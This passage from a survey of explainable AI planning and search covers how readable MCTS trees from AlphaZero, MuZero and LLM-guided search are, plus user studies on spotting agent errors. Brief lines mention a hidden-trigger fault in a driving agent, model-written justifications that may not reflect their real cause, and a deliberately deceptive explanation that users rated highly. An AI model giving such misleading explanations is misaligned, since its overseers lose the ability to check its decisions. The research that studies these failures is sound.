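"Why can't you do that?" is harder to answer, because the answer has to rule out every possible plan. Chakraborti and colleagues describe three approaches. An "excuse" is a small change to the starting facts that would make the problem solvable, such as giving a robot the key to a door. An abstraction is a simpler version of the problem that still has no solution, which makes the obstacle easier to see. A certificate is a formal proof that no plan exists. One kind consists of a set of situations that includes the start but not the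 goal, and a check that no action leads out of the set.

Such a certificate concerns the problem rather than the planner's search, but Chakraborti and colleagues say that it can be very complicated and is not meant for end users. They recommend it for debugging, including by algorithm designers, although their own table excludes algorithm designers from model-based explanations. There may be no short proof that a problem has no solution, so an explanation of the problem can be as unreadable as a search tree.

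For some problems, it may not be possible even to prove that no plan exists. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (Sarwar, 2025) applies replanning and model reconciliation to systems that combine discrete choices with continuous change, such as a robot that chooses a route and also manages its speed. Planning for these systems is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm can determine for every problem whether a plan exists. When the planner finds no plan, the user doesn't know whether none exists or the planner failed to find one. Sarwar therefore adds a separate check of whether any course of events within set limits could reach the goal. If none can, the user knows that no plan exists within those limits.

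### The reply from online search

Baier and Kaisers object that most explainable planning assumes a finished, optimal plan. If the plan is optimal, a user who disagrees must be mistaken, and the explanation only has to correct them. But a chess program or rescue robot searches for its next action under time pressure, acts, and searches again, so its plan is never finished. A grandmaster can also have good reasons to reject a program's analysis, and a rescue supervisor may have sensor readings that the robot lacks. Baier and Kaisers conclude that explanations have to carry information in both directions between the user and the system.

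The objection applies well to model reconciliation, which usually treats the system's model as the truth. It is less fair to Krarup and colleagues, who note that planners commonly return a valid plan rather than the best one, and who allow for a user who rejects the planner's choice in the end. But they too compare finished plans, and Cashmore and colleagues state that they assume a correct model with no uncertainty.

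Alternatives are also harder to compare when their values are only estimates. Anyone can add up the rover schedules and confirm that one takes 53.003 units and the other 63.006. But if a user asks a chess program why it didn't move the knight, a new search from the knight move returns another value estimate, which depends on how long the program searched and how its network scored the leaves. A gap of 0.02 between the knight move and the move it chose might vanish with a few thousand more simulations. Explainers that query a saved MCTS tree have the same problem, since the tree holds only estimates.

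### When the model itself is learned

Baier and Kaisers note that in some search systems, a neural network also supplies the model of the environment. No one has written down a list of actions and their conditions, so an explanation may have no statement like "Rover0 cannot reach the soil site" to cite. The program can still replan with the user's alternative, but the model it uses may be wrong.

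Suppose the rover planner had learned its map and wrongly concluded that Rover0 couldn't reach the soil site. Every step of the earlier exchange would go as before. The alternative would still take 63.006 units, the planner would still find no other useful job for Rover0, and checking the new plan against the model would reveal no errors. With model reconciliation, the planner would even tell a user who had watched Rover0 drive to the site that they were mistaken.

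## The view that search records leave the deciding judgements inside the network

A planner that has learned its map can answer every question coherently even if the map is wrong. Sceptics about search records have a broader version of this worry. In an AlphaZero-style system, a neural network supplies both the leaf scores and the priors, and the priors largely determine which moves the program examines. On this view, the tree shows what the program did with the network's judgements but not the reasons for them. A simpler objection is that the tree is too large for anyone to read.

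### The tree as a second black box

Baier and Kaisers call the search tree a different "black box". The phrase usually refers to neural networks, which have too many neurons and weights for anyone to follow. A search tree is also a large graph, but its elements are actions, situations and rewards. Baier and Kaisers point out that how easy a tree is to interpret depends on its size, although people tend to regard trees as easy to interpret.

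*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, reports that AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that came before AlphaZero, ran 1,600 simulations for each move in training, which took about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation adds a position to the tree, and the program stores four numbers for every legal move in that position. Early in a game there are up to 362 legal moves, counting the pass, so the record of a single decision can hold about 2.3 million numbers.

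Most entries in the search tree carry very little information. The tree lists some 580,000 moves, but 1,600 simulations can try at most 1,600 of them. For more than 99% of the moves, the record holds only a prior and three zeros.

*Structure and Reduction of MCTS for Explainable-AI* (2024) uses information theory to simplify such a tree, and computes some quantities needed for explanations during the search, with little overhead. The paper argues that the tree contains much of the algorithm's reasoning, a more hopeful view than that of the sceptics. Lu and colleagues also consider raw tree statistics hard for end users to interpret, and have a language model answer questions from them. Both methods help with the size of the tree, but the priors and leaf scores still come from a network.

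### Moves that the network keeps out of the search

AlphaZero's selection rule, given earlier, shows how much depends on the prior, P:

Q + c·P·√N/(1+n)

Here n counts the visits to one move and N the visits to all of them. Suppose that c is 1.5 and that the network gives a quiet rook move a prior of 0.8 and a knight sacrifice a prior of 0.01. The rook move's value estimate, Q, stays at 0.5 on the usual scale from −1 to 1. AlphaGo Zero starts every untried move at 0, so the sacrifice starts there too. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the rook move gets every visit until the sacrifice gets its first. After 100 simulations, the scores are:

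- Rook move: 0.5 + 1.5 × 0.8 × 10/101 ≈ 0.62
- Knight sacrifice: 0 + 1.5 × 0.01 × 10/1 = 0.15

If ten of the hundred visits had gone to other moves, the rook move would score 0.63. The sacrifice's score grows only with the square root of the simulation count, and it overtakes the rook move after about 1,270 simulations. Until then, the record contains no evaluation of the sacrifice. The 0 beside it is a placeholder, which a careless reader could mistake for a judgement that the position is even.

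The result is sensitive to the assumptions.

| Change to the example | Simulations before the sacrifice gets its first visit |
|---|---|
| None | About 1,270 |
| The sacrifice has a prior of 0.1 | About 25 |
| Untried moves start at 0.5, level with the rook move | About 80 |
| Untried moves start at −1, as if lost | About 10,200 |
| c follows the formula in MuZero, AlphaZero's successor | About 1,580 |

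The last row uses the formula for c from *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023). The value of c starts at 1.25 and grows slowly with the number of simulations.

A first visit may also come too late to change the move played. Suppose the sacrifice wins, and its value estimate is 0.9 from the first visit onwards. A program that plays the most visited move will still play the rook move until the sacrifice has about 1,270 visits, which takes more than 2,500 simulations in total.

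Real programs lose games this way. Lichess' *GM Andrew Tang defends humanity against Leela Chess Zero* describes a blunder by an early version of Leela, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's method. Leela's network assigned a probability of only 10% to the correct reply, a bishop check. Lichess estimated that a quarter of a second of thinking time would have prevented the mistake. AlphaGo Zero's designers guarded against such blind spots during training by mixing random noise into the priors at the root, with a weight of one quarter, so that the search might try any move.

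### Playing strength with and without search

One way to measure the network's contribution is to switch off the search and have the program play the move with the highest prior. Silver and colleagues did this with AlphaGo Zero, and Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues did it with AlphaZero and Leela in chess in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024). *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) gives ratings for an engine built on a small computing budget, and *CHSM8* (2026) gives them for a chess network called ChessLFM. The ratings are on the Elo scale, where a player rated 200 points above another should win about 75% of the time.

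| Program | Network alone | With search | Gain | Amount of search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (Go) | 3,055 | 5,185 | 2,130 | 5 seconds a move |
| AlphaZero (chess) | 1,777 | 2,470 | 693 | 400 simulations |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,858 | 566 | 400 simulations |
| Low-budget engine, 2026 | 1,658 | 3,251 | 1,593 | 100,000 searches |
| ChessLFM | 1,687 | 2,001 | 314 | Three moves deep |

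The ratings come from different tournaments, so only the gains within a row are informative. A search that always confirmed the network's first choice would not raise the rating, so gains of this size rule out the idea that the network decides everything.

A rating reflects whole games, and one bad move can lose a game, so puzzles are a closer test of single decisions. Ruoss and colleagues tested the programs on 10,000 chess puzzles, counting a puzzle as solved only if every move was right. Leela's policy network solved 88.6% on its own and 99.6% with 400 simulations. In most of the puzzles, then, the search chose moves that the network would have played anyway. Someone reading those trees would see most visits go to the move with the high prior, but would still not know why the prior was high. AlphaZero's weaker network relied more on search, solving 56.1% alone and 95.6% with it.

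Another test is to keep the search and change the network. Silver and colleagues combined AlphaGo Zero's search with four different networks. A more modern design added over 600 points, and merging the separate policy and value networks added about 600 more, partly because the merged network ran faster. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, gave Leela a new network and gained over 100 points at each of three time limits. The low-budget engine of 2026 also has a smaller version, whose network learned to imitate the larger one. The smaller version reached 2,873 with 100,000 searches per move, while the original reached about 3,114 with only 10,000, so the better network more than made up for a tenfold reduction in search.

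Search may hardly help a poor network. In *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025), 100 simulations per move raised one chess network's rating from 1,075 to 1,186, and a stronger one's only from 1,467 to 1,469. Training a network to predict future positions as well as the next move gained 653 points over a network that predicts only the next move. This training let the program look ahead without building a search tree.

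Training can also transfer much of what a search finds into a network. Ruoss and colleagues used Stockfish 16 to estimate the value of every legal move in positions from 10 million human games, then trained a network to predict the resulting estimates, about 15 billion in all. The network scores each legal move in a separate forward pass and plays the one with the highest score. It reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on Lichess, but only 2,299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people resign in lost positions where programs play on, and that programs may punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely.

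*How well do Lc0 networks compare to the greatest transformer network* (2024), Leela Chess Zero's reply to DeepMind, reports that Leela's newest policy network already solved more puzzles than DeepMind's best. Monroe and colleagues rated their network at 2,374 with a single forward pass and 2,466 with one pass per legal move. Their scale gives DeepMind's largest network the same 2,299, so 2,466 is close to what AlphaZero achieved with 400 simulations. Puzzle results are an uncertain guide to playing strength. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) reports a training method that raised a network's puzzle accuracy by about one percentage point without improving its play.

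### MuZero's tree of learned vectors

AlphaZero's tree at least consists of real positions, because the program knows the rules. MuZero has to learn where each action leads. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes its three learned functions:

- One turns the current board or screen into a vector, which is a list of numbers.
- One takes a vector and an action, and predicts the next vector and any reward.
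- One takes a vector and returns priors and a value estimate.

The search then runs much as in AlphaZero, except that every node holds a vector representing the situation. The network produces these vectors as well as the priors and leaf scores.

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) introduced MuZero, whose search tree stores a vector at each node. These vectors can represent whatever helps to predict future values and policies, and need not describe board positions. A chess player who opens a leaf of the saved tree finds a vector instead of a board, so cannot judge from it whether a score of 0.2 is fair.

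Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, tried to recover the missing boards. They trained MuZero together with a decoder, a second network that turns the vectors back into pictures. In Go and Gomoku, the pictures were accurate for the first few predicted moves and blurry after 20. In the video game Breakout, the decoder couldn't show the ball even on the current screen. The decoder may cause the blur, so a blurry picture doesn't prove that the vector has lost the information.

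In the decoded tree for a Gomoku position, one node had a player putting a stone on an occupied point, and another had White completing five in a row after Black had already won. The second node did no harm, because the value estimate still counted the game as a win for Black. Guei and colleagues found that such estimates stayed accurate for about ten moves past the end of a game.

MuZero can play well with a faulty model because MCTS averages the values of many nodes, and in Go the overestimates and underestimates partly cancel out. This complicates the proposal by Lam and colleagues that people check a tree one step at a time, since a checker could find many impossible positions in a tree that led to an excellent move. But averaging has limits. In Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man, MuZero's scores fell once the search grew to thousands of simulations.

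He and colleagues measured the model's errors in Breakout and two simpler control tasks, balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft. The errors grew as the model predicted further ahead, and were largest for action sequences the agent was unlikely to take. The researchers then replaced the priors with equal probabilities for all actions, and estimated leaf values by random play inside the model. Planning failed completely in Breakout and the landing task. They conclude that the priors save time and also keep the search in the region where the model is accurate. The tree's numbers are therefore least reliable for the unusual alternatives someone might ask about.

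### Stockfish and the itemised leaf score

Stockfish, the leading alpha-beta chess program, shows what readers lose when a network supplies the leaf scores. Stockfish 8, from 2016, still scored positions by adding up hand-written terms, measured in hundredths of a pawn. In an invented example, a score of +75 might consist of +100 for an extra pawn, +15 for mobility and −40 for an exposed king. A player who thought the king was safe could dispute the −40 and work out what difference it made.

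Stockfish 16 scores positions with a small, fast neural network. According to Ruoss and colleagues, its developers trained the network on the estimates of an earlier Stockfish that used human chess heuristics. People could break those estimates down into their parts, but the network returns only a total. A saved tree from either version can show which leaf decided the move. With the older version, a reader could also use a formula to find out why that leaf got its score.

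An itemised score could still be wrong, since formulas like these seem crude. Researchers can also apply the old terms to newer programs from outside. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, used Stockfish 8's terms to measure whether Leela's network prefers safe or aggressive moves. They warn that the network probably relies on features that these terms don't capture. This kind of breakdown describes the network's preferences in human vocabulary, whereas Stockfish 8 calculated its score by adding up the terms.

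### Tree search guided by language models

A language model can fill both of the network's roles in a tree search. It proposes next steps in a proof or a program, in place of the prior, and it may also score the partial solutions. The search then selects which partial solutions to extend. Sandmann and colleagues see a similar pattern in reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. The model acts as a policy that guides a search over possible chains, and training then condenses the successful chains back into the model, much as AlphaZero's training condensed its searches. Sandmann and colleagues offer this as a parallel and experimented only on chess networks.

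Such a tree is easier to read than MuZero's because its nodes contain text, but it can omit neglected alternatives that a chess tree would include. A chess program lists every legal move, so the knight sacrifice appears in the record with its prior of 0.01 and no visits. Nobody can list every possible next step in a proof. If the model never proposes induction, the tree has no entry for it, and a reader can't tell from the record that the search passed over an option.

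A reader can check some leaf scores more fully than others, depending on where the scores come from. A proof checker or a set of software tests can score a finished solution independently of the model. When the model gives a half-finished proof 7 out of 10, that score is as hard to explain as a chess network's score of 0.2 for a position. A justification the model writes alongside the score may not describe what produced it.

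### When the search overrules the network

The best reply to the sceptics is that search often changes the network's choice, and the record shows where. Silver and colleagues found that AlphaGo Zero's search usually selects much stronger moves than the raw network does. The record keeps each move's prior, which is the probability the network gave it before the search, along with its final visit count. If a move has a low prior but most of the visits, the search promoted it, and a reader can follow its branch to the positions that raised its value.

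Sandmann and colleagues tested this on 8,648 chess puzzles that Leela's network gets wrong, even though the right move ranks first at some intermediate stage of its forward pass. On each puzzle, they ran the search that Leela uses in training. The right move received 93.1% of the visits on average, and it was the most visited move in 99.4% of the puzzles. In one checkmate puzzle, the network gave the right first move a probability of 5.8%. A move with that probability, competing against the rook move in the earlier example, would get its first visit after about 57 simulations.

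In 45.6% of these puzzles, the winning line ends in checkmate. The rules of chess then determine the result, so the tree can fully explain the change without relying on the network's evaluation. In the other puzzles, the search has to rely on leaf scores from the same network that initially chose the wrong move. The network outputs move priors and a value estimate, which often favour different moves. In 97.0% of the puzzles, its value estimate was higher for the position after the right move than for the position after the move its priors favoured. The search followed the value estimates over the priors. The record shows this, but not why the network gave the better position a higher value.

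Puzzles also suit search unusually well, because each has one clearly winning line. In a quiet position, the moves may differ in value by a few hundredths, and the search can't reach a checkmate that would show which is best.

Baier and Kaisers suggest building explanations around such reversals. The program would point out moves that looked bad at first and turned out to be best, or the other way round, and explain why the network misjudged them, which would require research into the network itself. This would also make a large tree easier to examine, since a reader could start with the few nodes where the share of visits differs sharply from the prior. But it would miss a good move that the search never reached. After 1,000 simulations, the knight sacrifice has a prior of 0.01 and no visits, so the difference is too small to draw attention to the move.

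## Whether people can find errors by reading search trees

Most of the evidence on whether people notice mistakes in search trees comes from the Oregon State group, which built its Tug of War agent partly to find out.

### The Tug of War agent

Tug of War is a custom game made with the tools of StarCraft II, a strategy game. Each player defends two bases, one in each of two lanes. Every 30 seconds, both players choose a lane and buy buildings there, and each building produces one soldier a round. Of the three types of soldier, marines beat immortals, immortals beat banelings, and banelings beat marines. The soldiers march and fight on their own. The first player to destroy an enemy base wins, and if all four bases survive 40 rounds, the player with the weakest base loses.

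The agent, as Lam and colleagues describe it, has three learned parts:

- An action ranker scores the possible purchases, so that the agent can drop the ones that look weak.
- A transition model takes a situation and both players' purchases, and predicts the situation 30 seconds later.
- A leaf evaluation estimates the chance of winning from the point where the search stops.

At each decision, the agent keeps 20 possible purchases of its own and 10 of the enemy's, and predicts the result of each of the 200 pairs. From each result, it repeats the process with 5 purchases of its own and 3 of the enemy's. This produces up to 3,000 leaves, which are predicted states one minute ahead, and the agent then uses minimax to select a purchase.

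The leaf evaluation returns eight probabilities, two for each of the four bases. One is the probability that the base will be destroyed, and the other is the probability that it will end the game as the weakest. A reader can see which base the agent predicts it will destroy, but not why. The same network also ranks the actions, so a single misjudgement can both give a leaf a bad score and remove a good purchase before the search begins.

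### What five experts found

Lam and colleagues gave the trees to three of the system's developers and two of the agent's designers, who worked together for about four hours on 13 games the agent had lost. The early rounds were unproductive because nearly every purchase had the same estimated chance of winning. The team then focused on decisions just before the agent's estimate suddenly fell, and on decisions where it varied sharply from one purchase to the next.

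They found several predictions that the rules of the game make impossible:

- A base that was almost destroyed in round 39 had more health in round 40, although bases cannot recover.
- The enemy had two immortals but no building that could produce them.
- In two branches where neither player bought anything in the bottom lane, the number of marines there differed.
- The agent's base had practically no health left, which should have ended the game, but the tree went on for another round and gave the agent some chance of winning.

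The last error made a losing purchase look better than it was. Lam and colleagues say the error may come from the procedure that builds the tree, which should have counted the base as destroyed. This possibility weakens their claim that any weak play must come from the learned parts.

One flaw concerned judgement more than rules. Two nearly identical lines of play led to similar situations, but the agent predicted that it would destroy the top base in one and the bottom base in the other.

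Most of the flaws were easy to describe, so the team could also write a script to look for more of them. The script checked every tree from six lost games for predictions that a base would regain health. In four of the games, the agent made this error at its last decision before losing, and some of the predicted gains exceeded 10%.

The case study shows that people who built an agent can find real errors in its search trees. It doesn't show what share of the errors they found, because there was no list of known errors to compare against. It also doesn't show that the errors caused the losses, because the script did not check games that the agent won.

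### The same agent with and without its tree

Dodge, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)*, recruited people who knew strategy games but had not studied AI, and adapted the US Army's debriefing method to guide them. A facilitator first explains the game and the agent's objective. For each decision under review, the participant then says what should happen, watches what does happen, uses the agent's explanation to say why it happened, and suggests changes. At the end, the participant reviews the whole game.

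In the first study, 11 students followed these steps with a paper drawing of part of the tree. Most said the structure helped them, but several became sure they knew the agent's long-term plan, although the tree covered only two rounds and contained no such plan. People can evidently draw false conclusions from a tree even if they read its contents correctly.

The second study compared two explanations of the same agent. Dodge, Khanna and colleagues randomly assigned 22 students to see either several levels of the tree or just one, which showed only the possible purchases and their scores. Both groups used the review method and looked at the same seven decisions from a game the agent won. The researchers counted the written statements that drew on the explanation.

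| Kind of statement | Tree cut to one level | Deeper tree |
|---|---|---|
| Observation taken directly from the explanation | 7 | 23 |
| Inference about how the agent reasons | 9 | 16 |
| Bug report | 4 | 9 |
| Total | 20 | 48 |

According to Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, who summarize the research programme, 10 of the 11 people with the deeper tree made at least one such statement, compared with 5 of the 11 with the cut tree. The difference therefore did not come entirely from a few talkative people.

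The two groups' bug reports also differed in kind. All four reports from the group with the cut tree questioned the agent's strategy, such as why it bought nothing in round 36. Some people with the deeper tree made similar complaints, but others disputed a particular prediction. One wrote, "Only 2 immortals were created. Prediction of marines was wrong." People with the cut tree couldn't have spotted this error because they saw only purchases and scores.

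The counts are harder to interpret because a deeper tree gives people more to comment on, so some increase was likely even if they understood the agent no better. Dodge, Khanna and colleagues also counted expressions of confusion as bug reports, and did not score the reports against a list of known errors. They say the study was too small for a meaningful statistical comparison. The study suggests that a tree changes what people criticize, but does not show how many of the agent's errors they would catch.

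Many participants barely explored the tree. Of the 21 whose screen recordings were usable, 10 only panned and zoomed, so they saw nothing beyond the part the interface displayed at the start. Among the 15 who completed a workload questionnaire, those with the deeper tree reported less mental demand than the others but more frustration. One of them asked where the percentages came from. The tree could not show this because the percentages came from the network.

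### A structured review with ten known bugs

Khanna and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments, with 65 people who had played strategy games for at least ten hours and had never taken an AI class. This time the researchers had a list of ten known bugs, five at each of two decisions. All participants saw the same trees. They knew that the agent would lose and that their task was to find problems in its reasoning.

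The study used a coin flip to assign people to the review method. The 33 people in the review group had to say what the agent had done, why it had done it, and what they would change. They also had to finish one row of the tree before starting another, and could label each problem they found. The other 32 described what had happened and then searched the tree however they liked.

Each bug was worth two points, one for marking its location and one for describing it. Recall is the share of the available points that a person earned. Precision is those points divided by the maximum that the person's reports could have earned, so false alarms and repeated reports of the same bug lower it.

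| Average per person | Without the review method | With the review method |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 6.3 | 13.2 |
| Recall, all ten bugs | 0.080 | 0.233 |
| Recall, leaf evaluation bugs | 0.075 | 0.208 |
| Recall, transition model bugs | 0.086 | 0.258 |
| Precision | 0.116 | 0.179 |

The overall differences in recall and precision were both statistically significant. Khanna and colleagues also report that the review group was almost six times as likely to find any particular bug, but that figure is an odds ratio. The review group's recall was just under three times as high.

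Because everyone had the tree, the experiment tests the review method but not whether the tree helps. The 22-person study varied whether people had the tree, but it had no list of known bugs. Neither study measures how many more errors people find with a tree than without one.

It is also unclear which part of the method helped, because the review group had the extra questions, the requirement to finish each row and the labels all at once, and spent significantly longer on both decisions. People who used labels about AI concepts, counting or the game tended to score higher, with correlations of about 0.5. Many seem to have checked whether the numbers in the tree added up. One person noted that there should have been nine marines, but the tree showed six.

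Even with the review method, people missed over three quarters of what there was to find. Khanna and colleagues think that the two-hour sessions were probably too short. But in several ways the task was easier than reading an unaltered tree:

- The interface displayed only 5 of the 20 purchases: the top two, the middle one and the bottom two. The researchers chose this portion so that it contained every bug.
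- In pilot tests, people rarely found some of the agent's natural errors, so the researchers exaggerated nine of the ten bugs. In one, the tree predicted 21 marines in a lane with only four buildings to produce them.
- Eight of the bugs broke a rule of the game. The other two were predictions that clashed with those in neighbouring branches, such as a 0.1% chance of winning beside one of over 99% for almost the same purchase.

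The researchers exaggerated every bug except one, a single marine missing from a lane that should have been the same in every branch. Nobody in the group without the review method found it.

People would probably find fewer plausible but slightly wrong scores than the recall figures suggest, because none of the bugs required them to judge such a score. A leaf score like the decisive 0.2 in the earlier two-move example breaks no rule, so a reader would need to judge the position well to question it.

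These results matter most to an investigator, who can't conclude that a tree is sound just because a careful reader found nothing wrong with it. A developer can benefit from finding even two bugs out of ten. *Why did my AI Agent Lose?* (Tabatabai, Ruangrotsakun and colleagues, 2021) extended the review to whole games, single decisions and the explanation of each decision, which gives reviewers a more orderly way to reach the suspicious parts. The paper illustrated this with a worked scenario but did not measure how many errors people found.

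### Letting a computer search the tree

*Beyond Value* (Lam, Tabatabai and colleagues, 2022) extends the earlier script into a general tool that combines people's knowledge of what should never happen in a game with a computer's ability to check thousands of nodes. A user writes a rule, such as "a base's health never increases", and the software highlights every node in the saved trees that violates it.

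The developers tried the tool on one lost game, whose trees contained 103,520 predicted transitions. In 26,540 of them, about a quarter, the enemy's top base regained health. The tool also found 663 situations with immortals that no building could have produced, but only two such situations with banelings. The developers suspect this is because the agent had too little experience with immortals, which cost more and which it seldom bought.

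The same agent won 80% to 90% of its games against agents that did not search, so many of its impossible predictions evidently do little harm. Finding one therefore doesn't explain a decision. To show that an impossible prediction affected a decision, someone would have to correct it, rerun minimax and see whether the agent chose a different purchase.

Seven graduate students who had taken a course on reinforcement learning then used the tool. After a half-hour tutorial, they wrote 126 rules in the rest of a two-hour session. The researchers judged that 98 followed from the rules of the game and 12 described things that are usually true. The other 16 were wrong, so their violations would have been false alarms. About two thirds of the usable rules were original rather than adapted from the researchers' examples. This shows that people with some training can write good tests, but all seven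 used the tool, so we can't tell from this study whether they would have found fewer flaws by reading.

Most of the rules depend on facts that the user already knows, but the user has no such fact about what a leaf's score should be. Symmetry allows a partial check. The two lanes are equivalent, so swapping everything between them should swap the predicted outcomes and leave the overall chance of winning unchanged. If it doesn't, at least one of the two estimates is wrong, even if nobody knows the right one. This test requires new runs of the network, because the swapped situation isn't in the saved tree. It would also miss a misjudgement that affects both lanes equally.

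### Studies since 2023

Most later studies have not measured whether people can find errors in search trees. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), for example, 13 graduate students looked for a fault in a simulated driving agent that switched to different behaviour after a hidden trigger, but they worked from video clips of the agent rather than a tree.

Developers now build similar displays for the long records AI agents leave when they do research or programming tasks. *Atlas* (2026) arranges such a record as a tree that includes the paths the agent postponed or ruled out. *AgentGUI* (2026) tested a different interface on eight people, who answered 93% of questions about the agents' runs correctly, compared with 80% when they used a standard dashboard. As in the 65-person experiment, the record was the same in both conditions, so the gain came from its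 presentation. The questions covered matters such as what the agent had done, how long it took and what it produced, which are easier to answer than whether the agent reasoned well.

An, Baier and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling MCTS Explainability for Sequential Planning Through Computation Tree Logic*, surveyed 82 people about written explanations of how an MCTS program assigned passengers to vehicles. Participants rated these explanations above two alternatives for understanding, satisfaction, completeness and reliability. The ratings don't show whether participants could tell a good assignment from a bad one.

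*Explainable Search: An Exploratory Study in SameGame* (Sironi, Wilbik and Winands, 2023) gives a strong reason to distrust such ratings. The study's 22 participants, most of them familiar with AI, saw explanations of moves in a puzzle about clearing groups of coloured blocks. Explanations based on search statistics, such as how often the program had evaluated a move, averaged 2.47 out of 5 for usefulness. Those based on features of the board, such as group size, averaged 3.79. Each type of explanation came with a different board, which may account for some of the gap.

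The researchers also included one deceptive explanation, which gave bad reasons for the recommended move and good reasons for a rejected one. Participants rated it 3.55 for understandability and 3.45 for usefulness. Every explanation based on statistics alone scored lower for usefulness. Sironi, Wilbik and Winands suspect that its length made the deceptive explanation seem thorough and distracted people from checking whether the reasons made sense.

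## Whether a saved tree can answer "why not?"

The best reason for a decision may lie in a part of the tree that the search never built. In *Explainable Search*, Baier and Kaisers give the example of a chess student who asks a program why it suggests a timid move when it could take the enemy queen. The reason may be that taking the queen leads to a losing exchange, but the program may have spent almost no time on that line because its chess knowledge directed the search elsewhere.

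The selectiveness that makes MCTS efficient also makes "why not?" questions hard to answer. The search gathers the most data on the move it chooses and much less on the others, or none if a low prior kept a move out of the search. A program that divided its simulations evenly would have more data on the moves it rejected, but it would waste most of its time on bad ones. Sironi, Wilbik and Winands call for research on the trade-off between the quality of a search and the quality of its "why not" answers.

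People do ask "why not?", especially about hard decisions. In the passenger-assignment survey by An and colleagues, participants mostly chose factual questions in the simpler scenarios, and chose "why not?" questions more often when there were more vehicles to choose from.

### A rejection based on five simulations

The Gomoku position described earlier, from Kowalski and colleagues, shows that a program can reject a move on very little data. The program played K12. The figures below are for that move and two of the alternatives, with results from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win.

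| Move | Simulations | Average result | Estimated chance of winning | Rough 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K12 (played) | 1,111 | 0.098 | 55% | 52–58% |
| E12 | 95 | 0.032 | 52% | 41–62% |
| K14 | 5 | −0.600 | 20% | 1–72% |

If there were no draws, K14 won one simulation and lost four. The last column is a standard calculation that treats the simulations as independent games. They are not quite independent, but the calculation gives an idea of the uncertainty. K14 could be much worse than K12 or clearly better. The software's explanation nevertheless describes 84 of the alternatives, presumably including K14, as highly likely to lose.

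"Why not K14?" can mean "Why didn't the program play K14?" or "Why is K14 a worse move?" The tree is good evidence for answering the first question. It shows that the first few simulations of K14 went badly, so the program searched other moves instead. Five simulations are too few to answer the second question, and an explainer that uses them to answer it will sound far more certain than it should.

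It helps if the answer's wording shows how certain the comparison is. Baier and Kaisers (2020), in *Towards Explainable MCTS*, base their comparisons on confidence intervals, so their software describes some moves as "definitely worse", others as "probably worse" and others as possibly equal. They also suggest telling the user when the program has searched a move less and its estimate is less certain.

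### Summaries of the tree

Baier and Kaisers built software that explains searches in Connect Four and Breakthrough. It picks out the few possible futures that matter for the question, then summarizes everything beneath them in terms players know, such as which pieces are likely to be captured. When a user types "why not" and a move, the program shows the most likely continuation after its own choice and after the user's, and compares how often the simulations in each branch reached good or bad outcomes.

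This presents a comparison clearly, but a percentage doesn't show how many simulations it is based on. Suppose the opponent captures a certain piece in 400 of 1,000 simulations after the program's move and in three of five after the user's. The user sees 40% against 60%, but without two of those three captures, the 60% would have been 20%. Baier and Kaisers did not test the software on users, and they left the question of why MCTS did not explore a branch more deeply to later work.

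In *Structure and Reduction of MCTS for Explainable-AI*, Bustin and Goldman (2024) use information theory to simplify search trees. The simplified trees are easier to read, but they can't contain evidence that was missing from the originals. This follows from the data processing inequality, a theorem in information theory under which no calculation on a set of data can increase the information it contains about something else. If five simulations contain little information about K14, a summary of them can't add any.

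Some of the SameGame explanations avoid the problem by describing the board, since a program can count the groups of blocks after any legal move, even one it never simulated. But these explanations are less securely tied to the decision, because the program recommended moves for the scores they led to. Group size had some influence, since the program's simulations favoured building large groups. Sironi, Wilbik and Winands collected one rating for each pair of "why" and "why not" explanations, so their results don't show whether the "why not" half worked. They recommend testing the two separately.

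### One question, from wording to formula to answer

An and colleagues check the user's question against the tree by formal logic. Suppose that their planner assigns a passenger to vehicle 3, and a dispatcher asks why it didn't choose vehicle 1, which is closer. The explainer works through five steps:

1. It matches the question to a template, "Why wasn't [passenger] assigned to [another vehicle]?", and fills in passenger 1 and vehicle 1.
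2. It looks up the conditions that matter for this type of question and writes them as formulas. The capacity condition is AG(v_o ≤ v_c), where v_o is the number of people on board and v_c the number the vehicle can hold. The pickup condition is AG(t_est ≤ t_p + t_a), where t_est is the estimated time, t_p the requested time and t_a the delay allowed. A third formula does the same for the drop-off.
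3. It checks the situations in the saved tree against the capacity formula and, if none breaks it, against the two timing formulas. It records how badly each violation breaks the rule, such as the number of minutes late.
4. It compares the planner's scores for the two vehicles. In one of the paper's sample answers, the recommended vehicle scores 192 and the alternative 35.
5. It puts the results into a prepared text. The sample answer gives the two scores and adds that the recommended vehicle does over 400% better on the number of trips served and over 450% better on punctuality.

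The formulas are written in computation tree logic, a language for statements about branching futures. "A" means "on every branch" and "G" means "at every point along it", so AG(v_o ≤ v_c) means that the vehicle is never overfull in any future.

"Any future" means any future in the saved tree. If the search saved only five situations for vehicle 1, the formula can pass after five checks, and if it saved none, the formula passes automatically. One overfull vehicle is enough to show that the rule can fail, so a thinly searched branch can show that an option is risky but gives little assurance that it is safe. The scores have a similar weakness, because the sample answer omits the number of simulations that produced the 35.

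The translation into logic can also go wrong, even if the checking is perfect. An and colleagues translate a question about late arrival as AG(t_est > t_allowed) in one place and as AG(t_est ≤ t_d + t_allowed) in another, where t_d is the requested drop-off time. In their sample, the passenger is late in about 10% of the simulated futures. Both formulas are false, since the passenger is neither always late nor always on time. A plain yes or no would mislead the dispatcher with either formula. The explainer avoids this by reporting the 10%, an average delay of 23 minutes and a range of 19 to 27.

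### Searches that leave better evidence

A developer can change what the search saves instead of improving the explainer. Kowalski and colleagues do this with well-known additions to MCTS. None of the additions requires knowledge of a particular game, so their software works with over 1,400 games.

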